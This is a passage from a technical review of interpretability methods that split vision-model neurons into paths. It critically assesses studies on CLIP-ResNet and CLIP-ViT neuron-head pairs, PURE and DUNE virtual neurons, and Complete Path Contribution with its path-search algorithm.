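| Neuron 2384 with head 35 | routers | routers (+2.10), tutorials (−0.99), spur (−0.94) |
| Neuron 1300 | people | smileys (+1.60), masterpieces (+1.31), affiliated (+1.16) |
| Neuron 1300 with head 46 | people | cnn (+1.26), cto (−1.25), varsity (−0.99) |

The router pair is the best evidence for paths. Its leading word matches its images and has twice the weight of any other word listed, while the words for the whole neuron have no obvious connection to routers. But for the people pair, "cnn" and "cto" describe the images poorly, and "smileys", from the neuron's list, is closer if anything. All three pairs also have words with no visible link to their images, such as "grizzlies" for the butterfly pair.

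### The "butterfly clothing" example

The best-known example in the study is the path from neuron 624 through head 21. The neuron contributes most on pictures of butterflies in general, while the path contributes most on pictures of clothes with butterflies on them. Bu and Gandelsman take this as a sign that a path can isolate a sub-concept of what its neuron represents.

None of the listed words relates to clothing, and the appendix confirms that the full decomposition contains no clothing-related description. The path's direction is also much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". So the path adds "butterfly" to the image vector, and the only evidence that it does so mainly for clothing comes from its top images. A method that labels paths from their directions alone would have called this one "butterfly" and missed the link to clothing.

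All 48 paths from neuron 624 start from the same map of where the neuron is active, so only its head's attention weights can make one path favour clothing. If the clothing effect is real, head 21 would have to give butterfly patterns on clothing more weight, relative to living butterflies, than the other heads do. This can be checked, but Bu and Gandelsman do not report the result. The words they list for head 21 as a whole are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which suggest cameras and cars.

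The attention weights could also make a neuron's paths more alike than one would expect. The last image location, which is the bottom-right corner in OpenAI's code, gets a very large weight in every image. If most heads give it a large weight, a neuron's value in that corner strongly influences all of its paths. The published figure shows the weights averaged over the heads, so individual heads may behave differently.

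### How the examples were chosen

Bu and Gandelsman found the butterfly path by searching all 147,456 pairs for the one whose direction lies closest to the word "butterfly". The best match among so many candidates will usually look good, so it is weak evidence about a typical pair. They took the router and people pairs from four pairs drawn at random and left out the other two. They point out that even in these selected examples, the sixth image for the butterfly pair and the ninth for the router pair do not fit.

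The study also notes that a pair's top images resemble those of its neuron and not those of its head. The formula for a pair already makes this likely, because the pair and the neuron depend on the same activation map, while the head adds up the signals of all 3,072 neurons.

For a broader search, they looked for sub-concepts in six neurons. Since the word lists don't capture sub-concepts, they worked from images:

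1. They narrowed the search to thirty neurons whose main direction was especially close to some English word.
2. They selected six neurons at random.
3. They had ChatGPT compare the top images of each neuron with those of its pairs, decide whether a pair showed a sub-concept, and describe it.
4. They used the descriptions to choose about five of the 48 pairs per neuron, and inspected those themselves.

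The study found several sub-concept pairs in each of the six neurons, which makes it less likely that the butterfly example is a fluke. However, thirty neurons are about 1% of the layer, and the selection favours neurons that already match a word well. The most polysemantic neurons, which most need splitting, may be the least likely to be selected. The study also doesn't report how many of the 48 pairs per neuron showed a clear sub-concept, so a reader can't tell whether five good pairs were typical or the best available.

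ChatGPT proposed descriptions from the top images, and the researchers checked them against top images. This check could not show whether a description such as "butterfly clothing" also fit images to which the pair responds weakly. Nobody used the labels to predict a pair's response to new images, and nobody outside the project rated them.

### How mixed the pairs remain

Bu and Gandelsman compared the polysemanticity of pairs and neurons by taking the ten images (out of the 1,000) on which each unit contributes most and measuring how close together they lie in CLIP's image space. Their measure, inertia, is the sum of the images' squared distances from their centre. Low inertia suggests that the images have something in common. It is 0 for ten identical image vectors of length 1 and 9 for ten such vectors at right angles to each other.

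The study found that far more pairs than neurons have low inertia, and presents this as an advantage of the decomposition. But there are 48 pairs for every neuron, so pairs would be the cleaner kind of unit only if low-inertia pairs outnumbered low-inertia neurons by more than 48 to one, and the study does not report that ratio. Even a ratio of 48 could arise without any separation of concepts, because if a neuron already responds to one thing, its 48 pairs will tend to respond to that thing too, and each adds to the count.

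The small image set makes the measure less reliable. With 1,000 images and 1,000 categories, there is about one image per category on average. A unit that responded to only one category would have perhaps one good match, and its other nine "top" images would show something else, so it could wrongly look polysemantic. The problem is smaller for broad units, such as one for dogs, because many ImageNet categories are dog breeds. The measure could therefore penalise the narrow sub-concepts that paths are supposed to isolate, and it may understate the case for paths.

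### Segmentation

Bu and Gandelsman also tried to put the pairs to use. One application is semantic segmentation, which means marking every pixel of a picture with the class of thing it shows. CLIP never trained for this, but its activations retain some information about where things are. The method has four steps for each class, such as "dog":

1. Rank all the pairs by how closely their directions match the class name, and keep the top 20,000.
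2. For each of these pairs, take the map of where its neuron is active.
3. Take a second map that shows, for the pair's head, how strongly what the head passes on from each location points towards the class name.
4. Multiply the two maps location by location, and add up the products over all 20,000 pairs.

Multiplying the two maps can reduce the errors in each. It did so for a picture with a dog and a cat, where the combined neuron maps for "dog" highlighted the cat and the head maps gave the wrong sign to the region they highlighted.

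The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the method and the human annotators both assign to the class by the number that at least one of them does, and then averages over classes. On PASCAL Context, a standard set of annotated pictures, the results were:

| Method | Image model | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | RN50x16 | 16.5% |
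| Self-self attention | RN50x16 | 22.2% |
| MaskCLIP | RN50x16 | 22.8% |
| Head maps only | RN50x16 | 24.7% |
| Neuron and head maps multiplied | RN50x16 | 26.2% |
| SC-CLIP | CLIP-ViT | 40.1% |

The study reports the rise from 22.8% to 26.2% as a 15% relative improvement over earlier methods for CLIP-ResNet. Methods for CLIP-ViT score much higher, partly because CLIP-ViT keeps a finer grid of image locations. Bu and Gandelsman ran MaskCLIP themselves so that both methods would use the same model and cut up the images in the same way. This makes the comparison fairer than one with published scores.

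*Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) introduced MaskCLIP, which skips the averaging in the last attention layer and compares each location directly with the class names. The paper tested it on a smaller CLIP-ResNet and reported 18.5% for the plain version. Two refinements, which smooth the predictions and discard unlikely classes, raised this to 21.8%, an increase about as large as the whole gain from neuron-head pairs. Bu and Gandelsman do not say whether their version of MaskCLIP included these refinements.

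The head maps alone beat MaskCLIP by 1.9 points. Adding the neuron maps, using the pairs to match neurons to heads, contributes the other 1.5. The study includes no test with neurons and heads matched at random, so some of that 1.5-point gain may come from multiplying any two partly reliable maps. The method also uses the pairs only to decide which neuron maps to multiply with which head maps, and doesn't use the map of a pair's own contribution.

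The number of pairs the method needs is the strongest reason not to treat its success as evidence about what individual pairs mean. With the 100 pairs whose directions best match the class name, the score was 20.0%, below MaskCLIP. It rose to 26.2% with 20,000 pairs per class, although most of those match the class name much less well. Bu and Gandelsman remark that one would expect the opposite. PASCAL Context is usually scored on 59 classes, so if the method uses 20,000 of the 147,456 pairs for each class, a pair serves eight classes on average. The sum also gives the weakest match the same weight as the strongest. It can therefore locate a dog even if no single pair detects dogs.

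The appendix also describes an attempt to improve the maps by adjusting the few neurons that control the large weight on the last location. This raised the score by 0.36 points with 100 pairs per class, but with more pairs it made little difference or lowered the score.

### Tracking yellow cars and convertibles

The other application uses far fewer pairs and comes closer to testing their labels. Bu and Gandelsman used Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs with the year of each model. They chose the five pairs whose directions lie closest to the word "yellow" and measured the size of their contributions on each photograph relative to the whole image vector. They did the same for "convertible", then compared the scores for each year with the actual share of yellow cars and convertibles.

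The scores followed similar trends to the real shares. The reported average point-biserial correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". This correlation measures how well a number tracks a yes-or-no property, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. One pass through the model per image gives the scores for these and all other pairs, so running the method on large collections takes little compute.

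This is better evidence than the galleries of top images, because the words alone determined which pairs to use, and the photographs came from a different dataset than the one used to compute the directions. The pairs that write "yellow" are more active when a car is yellow. The two concepts came from an earlier study, which had used them on the same dataset. But two common visual properties are a small sample. Each score also combines five pairs, so the high correlation for "yellow" does not establish that each of the five is an interpretable unit.

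That earlier study, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), tracked the same trends using only the network's final image vector. It breaks the vector down into a weighted list of concepts and follows the weights for "yellow" and "convertible" from year to year. The weights generally matched the real shares closely and showed a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s, so tracking these trends doesn't require paths. Bu and Gandelsman give no correlations for that method, for the best five neurons, or for the similarity between the whole image vector and the word "yellow", so we can't tell from their figures whether splitting the neurons by head improved the tracking.

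## Splitting neurons by path in other image models

CLIP-ViT is a natural second test of the claim because it shares CLIP's text space with CLIP-ResNet but has a different architecture. Its neurons sit in MLP layers that alternate with attention layers. A neuron's signal can reach the output directly through the residual connections, through one later attention head, or by a longer route through several later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues studied the routes with exactly one head. A neuron's second-order effect is its total contribution along those routes.

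They had reasons to set the other routes aside. In an earlier paper, Gandelsman and colleagues had replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 1 to 3 percentage points in three sizes of CLIP-ViT. The total effect of changing a neuron is hard to interpret because later layers partly make up for the change, an effect called self-repair.

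### One direction for many heads

CLIP-ViT's output comes from one extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the image locations. As before, z(n,i) is the activation of neuron n at location i, and a(h,i) is the weight that head h gives that location. Leaving aside layer normalisation, the second-order effect of neuron n is

Σ over later heads h of [Σ over locations i of a(h,i) · z(n,i)] · v(n,h)

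The vector v(n,h) is the neuron's output weights multiplied by the head's fixed matrix and the final projection into CLIP's shared space. Each term of the outer sum is a neuron-head pair of the same form as in CLIP-ResNet. ViT-B-32, the model the team studied most closely, has 12 heads per layer, so a neuron with two layers above it has 24 pairs, each with its own fixed direction.

The formula doesn't require those 24 directions to agree, so the team tested whether they do by keeping only the best-fitting direction for each neuron, as in the CLIP-ResNet experiment. Doing this for all the neurons in a layer at once barely changed accuracy.

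Accuracy is a lenient test, though. In layer 9, the best direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects. The rest could be noise, or it could carry distinctions that aren't needed to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The comparison with CLIP-ResNet, where using one direction per neuron did lower accuracy, is also uneven because the neurons there carried everything that reached the output, while here the rest of the image vector stayed intact.

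The team compared second-order effects with indirect effects, which cover everything that changes in the output when someone alters the neuron:

| Effect of the layer-9 neurons | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance along the first direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing everything the neurons do lowers accuracy less than removing one kind of route because the two tests treat later layers differently. In the second-order test, the network runs normally and the researchers change only the terms in the final sum, so later layers don't react to the change. In the indirect test, later layers receive the altered signal and compensate. The 29.6% therefore indicates how much of the finished image vector came along these routes, rather than how much accuracy the network would lose without the neurons.

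Each neuron also matters for only a small share of images. Replacing a neuron's second-order effect with its average on all but the 2% or so of images where it was largest hardly changed accuracy. Doing the same on the 100 images where the effect was largest lowered accuracy markedly. A good description of a neuron may therefore need to cover only a small set of images, although its effect on the others may be weak rather than absent. The strongest effects came from layers 8 to 10 of the 12, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output. In the larger ViT-L-14, the effects were weaker and spread over more layers.

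Like the path sum for CLIP-ResNet, the formula leaves out a neuron's influence on the attention weights. It also ignores interactions between neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues list both as limitations, and ignoring interactions affects their main test of the labels.

### Testing the words with generated images

The team described each neuron's direction using orthogonal matching pursuit, which Bu and Gandelsman later applied to neuron-head pairs. The candidate descriptions were either common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 descriptions per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. Many of the lists mix concepts. For example, the top words for neuron 2914 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images show both cars and boats.

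If a neuron writes towards two unrelated concepts, a picture of one might make CLIP see the other. The team turned this into a test. For dogs and deer, it went as follows:

1. Take the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best separate the two class names.
2. Collect the 25 words that weigh most in those neurons' lists, leaving out synonyms of "deer".
3. Have a language model write picture descriptions that combine these words with "dog".
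4. Generate the pictures and remove by hand any that contain a deer or lack a dog.
5. Count how many of 100 pictures CLIP classifies as deer.

The baselines used random neurons, word lists computed from indirect effects, or the words closest to the difference between the two class names, which uses no neurons. The table gives averages over three repeats.

| Pictures of → misclassified as | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Closest words | Second-order effects |
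|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

This tests the words on new images. It also links the neurons' outputs to what activates them, because the trick works only if pictures of the listed things activate the neurons.

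The evidence is still modest. Even in the best case, more than three-quarters of the pictures failed to fool CLIP. For birds and frogs, the results for second-order effects and closest words overlap within the spread between repeats. Some failures may come from the image generator, or from other neurons that suppress the ones the test relies on. Each attack also pools words from 100 neurons, so a success doesn't confirm any single neuron's label.

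For segmentation, the team averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name. This separated objects from their backgrounds with an mIoU of 59.0%, compared with 58.1% for a method based on heads and 49.8% for raw attention weights. As in CLIP-ResNet, the paths are used only to select the maps.

### Splitting the output by head

The head-based method comes from the earlier paper, in which Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP-ViT's image vector into contributions from single heads and image locations. Each path here runs from a single head straight to the output. A head's contribution varies in many directions, so their algorithm, TextSpan, describes it with several sentences. From a pool of 3,498, it picks the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that variation and repeats the search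 on what is left.

They tested the result on ViT-L by keeping only the 64 heads in the last four layers, replacing everything else with its average, and replacing each head's contribution with a version built from 60 sentences. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. When they built these versions from common words or random vectors instead, accuracy was lower at every list length. The sentences therefore fit the heads better than arbitrary directions do.

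Some heads have a recognisable theme. The leading sentences for one are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and others specialise in colours, letters or the number of objects. The team added candidate sentences by hand after noticing such patterns, which made those themes easier to find. Many heads have no single theme. The team suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the candidate pool may lack the right sentences, or that some heads make sense only in combination.

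The team tested the labels by intervening on CLIP with the Waterbirds dataset, which shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CLIP often misclassifies a bird on the "wrong" background. The team mean-ablated the heads whose sentences concerned places. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while ablating ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In the larger ViT-H, the gain was smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%, but ablating random heads gave no gain. The labels were thus good enough to predict the effect of removing the heads.

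### Labels without a shared text space

Most image models have no text encoder, so they have no word vectors to compare a contribution with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, used CLIP's word vectors to study five other vision transformers. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained to classify ImageNet images, while DINO and DINOv2 were trained on images without labels.

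Their program first works backwards from a model's output, splitting every linear step into a sum and stopping at nonlinear ones. This gives the direct contribution of each head and MLP layer, whatever the details of the architecture. In principle it could also return paths through two components, but the team left those for future work.

The next step is to learn a linear map for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same picture. A penalty keeps every map close to a rotation, because an unconstrained map could enlarge a minor part of a contribution and make it look like the main one. CLIP's text encoder can then be used to label the mapped contributions.

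A label obtained this way might describe the map instead of the model. This can be checked for DeiT because its own classifier has a vector for every ImageNet class. Balasubramanian and colleagues used TextSpan to find the ten leading classes for each component, first with DeiT's class vectors and then through CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the classes matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with one shared map for all components. Two random lists of ten classes out of 1,000 would share about 1%, so the maps preserve some information about the classes. Most labels still differed, although some were near misses.

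Components also had less distinct roles than in CLIP. Many carried information about the same property, and single components of Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any property, although several together did. The team therefore scored every component for every property instead of giving each component one label. Ablating the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models tested, including CLIP. In DINO it rose from 80.0% to 91.1%, and in MaxViT from 77.7% to 81.4%. Unlike the earlier results for CLIP, these have no baseline in which random components are ablated.

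Training data seems to matter as much as architecture. When the team mean-ablated layers from the last one backwards, the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon fell to zero. The accuracy of the four models trained on ImageNet fell to zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. DINO is one of those four, though its architecture is very similar to DINOv2's. Models of nearly the same design can therefore differ in how far their useful paths concentrate in a few late layers.

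### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

The studies discussed so far follow a neuron's or head's signal forwards to the output. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) instead looked at the paths that lead into a neuron. They hypothesized that a polysemantic neuron receives each of its concepts from a different set of neurons in the layer below.

Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs:

| Image | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | Neuron's activation |
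|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maze | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The activation is 5 in both cases and can't tell the two images apart, but the contributions can. PURE uses this in four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images on which the neuron is most active.
2. For each image, multiply the activation of every neuron in the layer below by the gradient, which measures how strongly the neuron under study responds to it.
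3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. Treat each group as a "virtual neuron", and assign a new image to the group whose average list is closest.

A virtual neuron is a pattern across many short paths, and no single path has to be interpretable on its own. PURE therefore supports a weaker claim than "individual paths are interpretable."

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. To test whether it grouped similar image parts together and separated different ones, they cropped each image to the part that mattered for the neuron and measured distances between the crops in CLIP's image space. With two to five groups per neuron, PURE separated the crops better than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer. For ResNet-101 with two groups, it did almost as well as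 clustering the crops directly with DINOv2. Activations do worse because they reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations also vary with any boats or aeroplanes in view.

The paper's appendix roughly indicates how common such neurons are. Clustering each neuron's crops by CLIP similarity produced much improvement in only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. PURE's results for five randomly chosen neurons are more informative than striking cases such as the neuron for both printed letters and orcas. Two of the five already had one meaning, two split cleanly, and one seemed to have three meanings, which two groups couldn't separate.

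K-means always returns the number of groups the user specifies, even for a neuron with one meaning, and dividing almost any set of images makes each part more uniform. Outperforming another clustering method therefore doesn't show that a neuron needed splitting. Unlike PURE, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) addresses this by calibrating its index against chance. It reports much more polysemanticity in the later layers of a ResNet-50 than in the earlier ones.

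Using CLIP to score methods causes a further problem. One ResNet-50 neuron appears to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, although the network seems to treat them as the same thing. A method that correctly left this neuron whole would therefore score badly.

### From virtual neurons to real ones

PURE sorts images but doesn't change the network, so nobody can switch off a virtual neuron or generate an image that activates it. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the split into a ResNet-50. They replaced a neuron with two copies and removed the other concept's inputs from each copy. A third channel subtracts the contributions that both copies include, which restores the original sum.

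Their main example is a neuron that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Across all the neurons they split, the copy that matched an image's class averaged 114% of the original activation for one class and 125% for the other, while the other copy averaged −9% and −21%. The copies separated the classes cleanly on images the team had not used to make the split. But the method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. The team also defines a polysemantic neuron as one whose inputs differ between two classes, which is the kind of neuron where splitting by inputs should work best.

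*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for class labels. It clusters contributions much as PURE does, but it also infers the number of groups and then divides the neuron's input weights among new subunits. In the example above, the dog subunit would get all of the weight on input 1 and half of the weight on input 3. Its activation would be 4.5 for the dog and 0.5 for the maze. The maze subunit would have the reverse, so the two would sum to 5 for either image. Any division of the weights gives an exact sum, so the evidence for a particular division has to come from how well its subunits match concepts.

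One measure scores how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across the whole image set. On DINOv2, with eight times as many subunits as original units, the score rose from 10.5 for the original units to 34.1 for the subunits. The best sparse autoencoder, a separately trained model that extracts learned features, scored 33.0 with the same number of units. This measure is closer to Oikarinen and colleagues' standard than PURE's distances are, because it also counts images that activate a unit weakly.

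The choice of original units may exaggerate the gain. The layer has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so the original units appear to be entries in an MLP layer's output rather than neurons after a nonlinearity. Such entries depend on the choice of coordinates and have less reason to be meaningful even before splitting. A similar concern applies to *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), which clusters a language-model neuron's examples using the entry-by-entry product of its input weights and the vector that enters the MLP layer.

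Bağcı and colleagues point out that subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept and that many subunits are weakly active or negative on a given image. Their method covers linear layers and the simplest convolutions, but not yet attention heads.

### Pathways from single pixels

In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) started from the input pixels. They used VGG-16, an older convolutional design without residual connections, trained on small photographs and on handwritten digits. They define a "pathway" as all the paths from one pixel to one feature map, the grid of a neuron's activations across the image. In the examples they plotted, the ten strongest pathways in each layer led to almost all of the ten feature maps most important for classification. Pictures of the same category also had more similar main pathways than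 pictures of different categories.

Their measure of strength is hard to interpret as a contribution, because they add 1 to every weight before multiplying the weights along a path. A weight of −0.2 then acts like 0.8, so an inhibiting connection counts as a supporting one, and the pathways no longer sum to the network's activations. The results may help locate the parts of an image that matter, but they provide little evidence about whether a path has its own meaning.

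### What recurs and what has not been repeated

Studies found neurons with several meanings in CLIP-ViT, ResNets and DINOv2, and knowing where a signal came from often helped to separate those meanings. However, the units that worked were mostly groups of paths. A second-order effect combines all the later heads, and a virtual neuron combines all the inputs from the layer below. None of these studies tested single neuron-head pairs, so none repeats the CLIP-ResNet result in another architecture.

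CLIP-ViT would be the obvious model to test. A researcher could label each neuron-head pair in layer 9 of ViT-B-32 separately and check whether those labels predict responses to new images better than whole-neuron labels do. The pairs could differ because half of the variance lies outside the first direction.

The scores can't be compared across studies, since one measures accuracy after a replacement, another the similarity of image crops, and another the success of generated pictures. Even within one study, such measures can give opposite rankings. In Bağcı and colleagues' results for DINOv2, the directions found by principal component analysis had less similar top images than the original units (a coherence score of 33.0 against 36.2), but a single concept predicted the directions' activation better (14.5 against 10.5).

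## Exact path contributions in small networks, a vision transformer and a retina model

Bu and Gandelsman could split CLIP-ResNet into paths only after its last ReLU, because multiplying out the brackets doesn't work across a nonlinear step. Liu and colleagues handle nonlinear steps by changing the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. They record how much of each small change in the output travels along each path, then add up these amounts. They tried their method, Complete Path Contribution, on small digit classifiers, a vision transformer and a model of the mouse retina.

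### Adding up small changes

Over a very small change in the input, a nonlinear network behaves like a linear one whose weights are derivatives, the rates at which each neuron responds to the neurons before it. Multiplying the derivatives along a path gives that path's share of the change in the output. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, with every input value moving in a straight line between the two. The contribution of a path is then

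C(path) = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) · … · (∂A₂/∂A₁) · (∂A₁/∂A₀) · (∂A₀/∂α) dα

The path starts at the input value A₀, passes through the neurons A₁ to A_(L−1), and ends at the output A_L. The last factor is the difference between the input value and its baseline.

In a ReLU network, each derivative equals a weight while the neuron is on and zero while it is off. A path's contribution is therefore the change in its input, times the weights along the path, times the fraction of the line on which every neuron on the path is on. Take the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from earlier, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the neuron is on for half of the line. Each input contributes 1 × 1 × ½ = ½, and the two contributions add up to the output of 1. The bias contributes nothing because it doesn't change along the line.

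At every point on the line, the chain rule makes the path products sum to the output's total rate of change. The contributions of all paths therefore sum to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Liu and colleagues define the contribution of any larger part as the sum over the paths that run through it, so sorting all the paths into groups that don't overlap leaves the total unchanged. They call this property hierarchical completeness. Like the bracket argument for linear networks, it holds for random weights too.

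Some of these groups correspond to older measures. Adding up all the paths from one pixel gives Integrated Gradients, an established way of scoring pixels. Adding up all the paths through one neuron gives its conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced as the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. The path measure is equivalent to the "influence paths" of earlier work on language models. Liu and colleagues add the guarantee for every level of grouping, which lets them compare paths, edges and neurons on one scale. They also add a way to find the strongest paths.

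### Cancellation in a four-path network

The nonlinear version of the small network takes inputs a and b and computes c = a × b, then d = a + b − c. With a = −1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero for both inputs, the output is −1 + 2 − (−2) = 3.

Along the line, a = −α and b = 2α. For the path a → c → d, a changes at a rate of −1, c responds to a at a rate of b = 2α, and d responds to c at a rate of −1. The product is 2α, which integrates to 1. The other paths work the same way:

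| Path | Rate of change at α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | −1 | −1 |
| a → c → d | 2α | +1 |
| b → c → d | 2α | +1 |
| b → d | 2 | +2 |

The contributions sum to 3, as they must. Input b accounts for all of it, and the two paths from a cancel exactly, as they did in the linear version.

In this nonlinear version, however, d still depends on a even though the total is zero. At this input, d changes with a at a rate of 1 − b = −1, so a small increase in a lowers d by the same amount. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For sufficiently flexible models, scores that must add up to the change from a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds to a change in one input. They attribute this both to the requirement that scores add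 up and to the influence of a baseline that may be far from the input.

The +1 for a → c → d is itself partly a convention, because c depends on a and b jointly. Suppose the inputs move from the baseline one after the other instead of together:

| Order of movement | a → d | a → c → d | b → c → d | b → d | Total for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| a, then b | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
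| b, then a | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

Every row sums to 3, but a's total can be negative, zero or positive. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) discusses how each route from baseline to input defines a different attribution method. Here, the straight line gives the average of the two one-at-a-time orders, which is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Liu and colleagues note that the straight-line result and the Shapley value agree for this network but need not agree in general.

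### One neuron with 16,384 paths

Liu and colleagues trained their main classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each and ten outputs, one score per digit. They searched the first layer for a neuron that is often active and contributes substantially overall, but whose activation poorly predicts its contribution. They picked neuron 13, which is active on images of a 3 but adds almost nothing to the score for "3".

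Neuron 13 had little net effect on the score for "3" on these images because strong positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. Both were about as large as they are for scores that the neuron clearly raises or lowers. The contributions came through 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes from the neuron to the score, one for each choice of a second-layer and a third-layer neuron. Each route combines all the paths from the pixels into neuron 13. Some second-layer neurons had small totals because strong paths through them cancelled, and others because all their paths were weak.

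The selection favoured a neuron with cancellation, so Liu and colleagues also measured cancellation across the whole first layer. For each neuron, digit and score, they divided the sum of the contributions' absolute values by the absolute value of their net contribution. A ratio of 1 means no cancellation. The ratio was roughly three times as large for a neuron's paths as for its 128 outgoing edges, and the results barely differed among three networks trained from different random starting weights.

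Part of this increase follows from the arithmetic of splitting. If an edge contributes 2 and splits into paths that contribute 5 and −3, the total absolute contribution goes from 2 to 8. Splitting never lowers this total, so finer units will show at least as much cancellation in any network. Liu and colleagues do not report the ratio for untrained networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the threefold increase comes from training.

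The study checked the contributions against interventions. Replacing the signals along all of neuron 13's positive paths with those from a black image changed the output by close to the amount that the contributions predicted. The same was true for the negative paths and for all the paths together, across the 100 combinations of digit and score. The effect of replacing a single path depended on which others were replaced at the same time. For the 100 strongest paths, the difference between the contribution and the measured effect was small compared with how much that effect varied. This is good evidence that the cancelling paths affect the output, but it does not show what any of them detects, and the study does not try to label them.

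Describing neuron 13 seems to take roughly as many paths as downstream neurons, although the paths are a much smaller fraction of their total. Liu and colleagues reconstructed the neuron's contributions over the 100 combinations until the average cosine similarity reached 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The fraction of paths needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of downstream neurons, but there are 128 times as many paths as neurons in a layer. If the reconstruction took 10% of one layer's neurons, it would use 13 neurons, compared with 16 paths at 0.1%. Counting both downstream layers would raise the 13 neurons to 26. This resembles the CLIP-ResNet result, where sparse pairs outnumbered neurons.

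For the whole network, covering half of the output's change took far fewer neurons than paths. It took nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer, or about 13 neurons, compared with about 1% of the edges or less than 0.1% of the paths. There are about 1.6 billion paths from the 784 pixels to a given score, so even that small share could be up to 1.6 million paths.

### Searching 10^28 paths

Liu and colleagues also needed a way to find the strongest paths without listing all the others. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact and fast solution to a simpler version of this problem, in networks that process connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule. The method scores each path as a single product of numbers, so the strongest continuation from a given neuron is the same however the signal got there. The search can therefore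 work backwards from the output and store only the best continuation from each neuron.

Integration breaks this shortcut. A computer approximates the integral with a number of steps, and a path's contribution becomes a sum of products, one per step. A continuation that is strong at one step may be weak at the next or have the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues therefore use a best-first search that relies on upper limits:

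1. Working backwards from the output, find the largest product, ignoring signs, that any continuation from each neuron could have at each step.
2. Build paths from the input, one neuron at a time. For each partial path, multiply the size of its product so far at each step by the limit from stage 1 and add up the results. No completion of that partial path can have a larger contribution.
3. Always extend the partial path with the highest limit.
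4. Report a complete path as soon as its contribution is at least as large as every limit that remains.

Suppose two partial paths have limits of 5 and 3 on the contribution of any complete path that begins with them. Extending the first gives complete paths that contribute 4 and 1. The search can immediately report the path that contributes 4, because no extension of the second partial path can contribute more than 3.

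On the 12-layer network, which has roughly 10^28 paths, the search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop. The result is exact for the chosen number of integration steps, and if the search is stopped early, the list so far is still correct. But the search is not guaranteed to be fast, and it can use a lot of memory. The 12-layer run needed 80 gigabytes at its peak, more than twice what the laptop had. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Liu and colleagues estimate that one table of derivatives between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes. They don't report how much of the 12-layer network's output the 100,000 paths account for.

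In the three-layer classifier, a simpler method that keeps only the most important neurons in each layer had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested to include all of the strongest ones. Analysts who search for paths only among the most important neurons can therefore miss strong paths.

### How much the baseline matters

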